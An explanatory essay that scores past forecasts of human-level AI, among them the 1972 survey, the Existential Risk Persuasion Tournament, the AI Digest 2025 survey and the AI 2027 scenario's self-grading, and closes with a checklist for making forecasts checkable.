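In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI in the best-known study of older forecasts. Over a third put its arrival 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions closely resembled those of non-experts and those that had already failed. These findings suggest that many people chose a number of years that felt right instead of calculating a date from evidence, but they don't show that predictions whose dates had not yet passed were wrong.

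The people in the collection were not a fair sample of AI researchers. Muehlhauser examined 65 individual forecasts from it and found that 46 came from three groups: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from futurists who corresponded with one another from the 1990s, and 23 from people the writer Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Contractors working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, had assembled the original collection. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, was one of the futurists, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website MIRI had created. A search that began among machine-learning researchers might have produced quite different dates.

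Muehlhauser also read the famous early predictions in context and concluded that the hype of 1956 to 1973 was real but that later writers often exaggerate it. In 1960, Herbert Simon forecast that machines would be capable of any human work within 20 years, but he also listed jobs in which people would keep an economic advantage. A 1970 magazine article quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it.

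A 1972 survey gives a better idea of what researchers thought at the time, and its forecasts can now be scored. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. No such machine existed in 2022, so the first two groups were wrong. The third group was the largest, but its view is rare among the famous quotations. Muehlhauser suggests that researchers who expected slow progress may have been less motivated to write about it.

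### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, is a much better source for scoring. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions alone and then in teams, and wrote down their reasons. For distant events, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer. This gives them a reason to think carefully, but it cannot show whether the consensus is right.

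Several questions were about the resources AI developers would use. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the answers with Epoch AI's estimates. The ranges below run from the median low estimate to the median high one, and the last column uses the observed rates discussed earlier.

| Input | Superforecasters | Experts | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run in 2024 | $35 million | $60 million | Already $60 million in 2023 |
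| Yearly growth in that cost | 1.06- to 1.11-fold | 1.06- to 1.20-fold | 2.6-fold |
| Yearly algorithmic progress | 1.2- to 1.6-fold | 1.4- to 1.7-fold | About 3-fold |

The last row is the loosest comparison, because the tournament asked about image recognition and the threefold figure comes from language models. The error in the spending forecasts is much clearer. If spending grew at the rate implied by the superforecasters' median forecasts for 2024 and 2050, the largest training run of 2030 would cost about $57 million, a seventh of what GPT-4.5 is thought to have cost in 2025.

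The teams gave reasons that sounded sensible in 2022. Training costs seemed stuck at around $10 million for several years, technology companies were cutting budgets, and developers appeared to be running short of text. Some forecasters also expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to hold costs down. In practice, developers increased their spending when they could get more for each dollar. A few participants argued that competition between rich companies, or revenue from AI products, would push spending up.

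The experts began with much higher forecasts of training cost but lowered them after talking to the superforecasters, which made them less accurate. By contrast, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument hardly changed either group's forecasts of the risks to humanity.

As with Cotra's model, these errors moved the forecast date by decades. Hadshar put the tournament's figures for spending and algorithms into a version of the Direct Approach whose default median for transformative AI was 2036. The superforecasters' inputs moved that median to 2065, and the experts' inputs moved it to 2052. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* notes that the tournament's forecast of computation per dollar was also too low. Participants had to use retail prices, though, and large companies pay less.

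By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the average probabilities that participants had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
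| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Treating each row as a yes-or-no question gives an average Brier score of 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Both are far worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. But this is a small sample of four results, all of which depended on progress in language models.

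The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The typical participant easily beat educated members of the public, but not a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. Taking the median of the participants' answers improved accuracy considerably. Participants did not generally underrate technology. For example, they expected direct capture of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 to be at least 30 times what it actually was.

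Researchers can also find some mistakes without waiting for outcomes, by looking for contradictions. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that the median expert gave a 16% chance that world output would grow more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 10% chance that this would happen before 2100. The period before 2100 includes the period before 2070, so the second probability can't be lower than the first. If the same people answered both questions, some of them contradicted themselves.

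The forecasts also depended heavily on the wording of the question. The superforecasters gave a median date of 2060 for an "advanced AI" that could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions, solve programming problems and learn an old video game quickly. But they gave only a 13% chance by 2070 of AGI, which the institute defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or change the world as much. Anyone who scores these forecasts in 2030 or 2060 will have to say which question they are scoring.

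### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people around the start of 2025 to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. It recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were unusually optimistic about the speed of AI progress. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the results.

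| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts' reference score = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
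| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, except those for Cybench. Some people who underestimated the Cybench score had not extended the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores.

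The forecasts underestimated revenue more than any other quantity, partly because the starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The three companies' total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure therefore explains roughly half of the error on a logarithmic scale, and the rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold rather than 3.4-fold. When a quantity grows this fast, forecasters need to check its current value as carefully as its growth rate.

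The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, no better than answering 50% each time. Respondents had doubted that models would give much help to people without expert training. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped that category.

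Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected them later. Cotra, whose 2020 model had badly underestimated algorithmic progress, finished third out of 421. Epoch AI explains that people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what they mean, as Lifland and Erdil do.

### The grading of AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, fully automates coding early in 2027 and develops superintelligence by the end of that year. The project included many figures so that it could check them later, and has since graded its predictions for benchmark scores, time horizons, computing power, revenue, public attention and how much AI speeds up AI research.

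For each quantity, they estimate a pace, where 100% means that events are on schedule. If a score rises from 20% to 60% in six months in the scenario, but real models take eight months to make the same gain, the pace is 6 ÷ 8, or 75%.

The authors first graded their predictions for 2025 in early 2026 and estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. They averaged the predictions within each category, then combined the categories. A plain average of the 15 predictions would have been 75%, and the median was 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, so compute was probably closer to schedule than most other things. The authors preferred the lower figure because they are more uncertain about what AI can do with a given amount of compute than about the compute itself.

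In August 2026 they estimated a pace of roughly 70–90%, depending on which metrics they included and how they combined them. Progress may have sped up, but the two results are not directly comparable because the authors had removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025, and had begun to estimate the research speed-up separately for public and internal models.

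Of the numerical forecasts, the one for public attention was the furthest off, because the survey the authors had chosen showed no increase. The research speed-up was also well behind the forecast, partly because the authors had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping with research when the scenario began.

The scenario also had mixed success in predicting events. The early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", was close to what happened. In the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects, but the authors found no sign of this. They also judged that Anthropic and OpenAI lacked OpenBrain's protection against criminal groups and disloyal staff. In late 2025, the leading company was at most two months ahead of its American rivals, compared with three to nine months in the scenario. The authors had too little information to grade the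 forecast for the largest Chinese company's computing budget.

A pace can be turned into a new date:

new date = start + (forecast interval ÷ pace)

The authors calculated that at 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. That result fits if the count starts at publication, in April 2025, and the scenario reaches an Automated Coder about 20 months later, in December 2026. Dividing 20 months by 0.75 gives just under 27 months, which ends in June 2027. The same dates fit Kokotajlo's calculation that a pace of 60% would mean early 2028.

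The choice of milestone changes the date by several months. The scenario's own term, "superhuman coder", describes a slightly stronger system, which appears in March 2027.

| Pace | Automated Coder (December 2026 in the scenario) | Superhuman coder (March 2027) | Superintelligence (December 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | February 2027 | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| 75% | June 2027 | October 2027 | October 2028 |
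| 70% | August 2027 | December 2027 | January 2029 |
| 60% | January 2028 | June 2028 | September 2029 |

Adjusting a scenario's dates for the observed pace of events has to start from the date of publication, not the date of grading. By August 2026, 16 months after publication, events moving at 75% of the scenario's pace had reached only its April 2026. Eight scenario months remained before the Automated Coder, which would take nearly 11 real months at that pace. Counting only the four months from August to December would leave out the delay that had already built up.

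The formula also assumes that the pace stays the same. The first grading used it to put the period from full coding automation to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Acceleration beyond what the scenario already includes would move it earlier.

### How far to trust the scores

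The *AI 2027* team chose the metrics, made some of the measurements and then graded the result. They now wonder whether to count public attention, since it doesn't make AI improve faster. That is a fair argument, but they made it after seeing a bad result. If four categories had a pace of 90% and a fifth had made no progress, leaving out the fifth would raise the average from 72% to 90%. When a reader objected that the team's impression of growing public interest was less reliable than the survey, the team agreed that others should trust the survey more. They have also published their individual grades for 2025, so anyone who disagrees can calculate a different average.

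Vague predictions give the grader even more freedom. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) reports that 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 did not. It counted a predicted "major research breakthrough in the physical sciences" by DeepMind as a success on the evidence of three papers in mathematics and materials science. The prediction that deep learning would "continue to dominate the discussion" got half credit, with a note that it was unclear how to evaluate it. One of the nine predictions for 2027 consists only of the words "AGI 2027." None of the 69 graded predictions has a probability attached, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or check calibration.

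Grading an old forecast against a newer one is riskier still. Lifland had forecast that a superhuman coder would arrive around 2030, while the project's model gave December 2028. In August 2026, he thought his later date looked more accurate. If AI can replace every human researcher at an AI company in 2027, as he and his colleagues thought likely by November, even the model's date was too late.

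High benchmark scores can also exaggerate progress towards human-level AI. Epoch AI points out that the tasks in RE-Bench are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves enormous programs and many things happening at once. Naam's comparison of time horizons with work inside AI companies suggests that the gap between benchmarks and real work is large. Revenue provides some evidence to the contrary, because customers paid much more for AI in 2025 than even very optimistic forecasters had expected. It is safer to score a forecast on both benchmarks and real-world measures such as revenue.

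Whether people who forecast the next year accurately are also right about when human-level AI will arrive is the hardest thing to establish. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risks. This is only indirect evidence about dates, and many of the questions concerned energy or weapons instead of AI. Still, it gives little support for adopting the date given by the most accurate short-run forecasters.

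Short-run accuracy matters more when the question is about an input to the forecast. A person who expects training costs to grow 10% a year, and sees them more than double, has to revise any forecast date that depended on that growth rate.

Forecasters could also choose interim questions that address their disagreements more directly. In one experiment, researchers interviewed AI specialists and superforecasters about which events would change their minds on the risk of human extinction from AI. The resulting questions about 2030 were, on average, nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The AI Futures Project could use a similar list for its forecasts of dates. When a reader asked which milestones would resolve the long-standing gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts, those who replied acknowledged the problem but named none.

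### A checklist for a forecast that others can score

- Define the milestone, including the tasks, the standard of performance and the maximum cost, and say who will decide whether AI has reached it.
- Give probabilities for several dates, such as 2028, 2032 and 2040, and make sure that they never fall as the dates get later.
- State the effective compute you think the milestone requires, as a range and as a multiple of a named model.
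- Forecast the cost of the largest training run, computation per dollar, algorithmic progress and available electricity for each of the next few years. Record today's values and their dates.
- List any conceptual breakthroughs you think are missing, and say what would count as finding one.
- Add at least ten predictions that will resolve within six to 24 months, with a probability for each. Include some about useful work as well as benchmarks.
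- Decide in advance how to combine the results, and what to do if someone stops publishing a measurement.
- Say which results would change your date, and by how much.
- Keep the original text public, and ask someone who disagrees with you to grade it.
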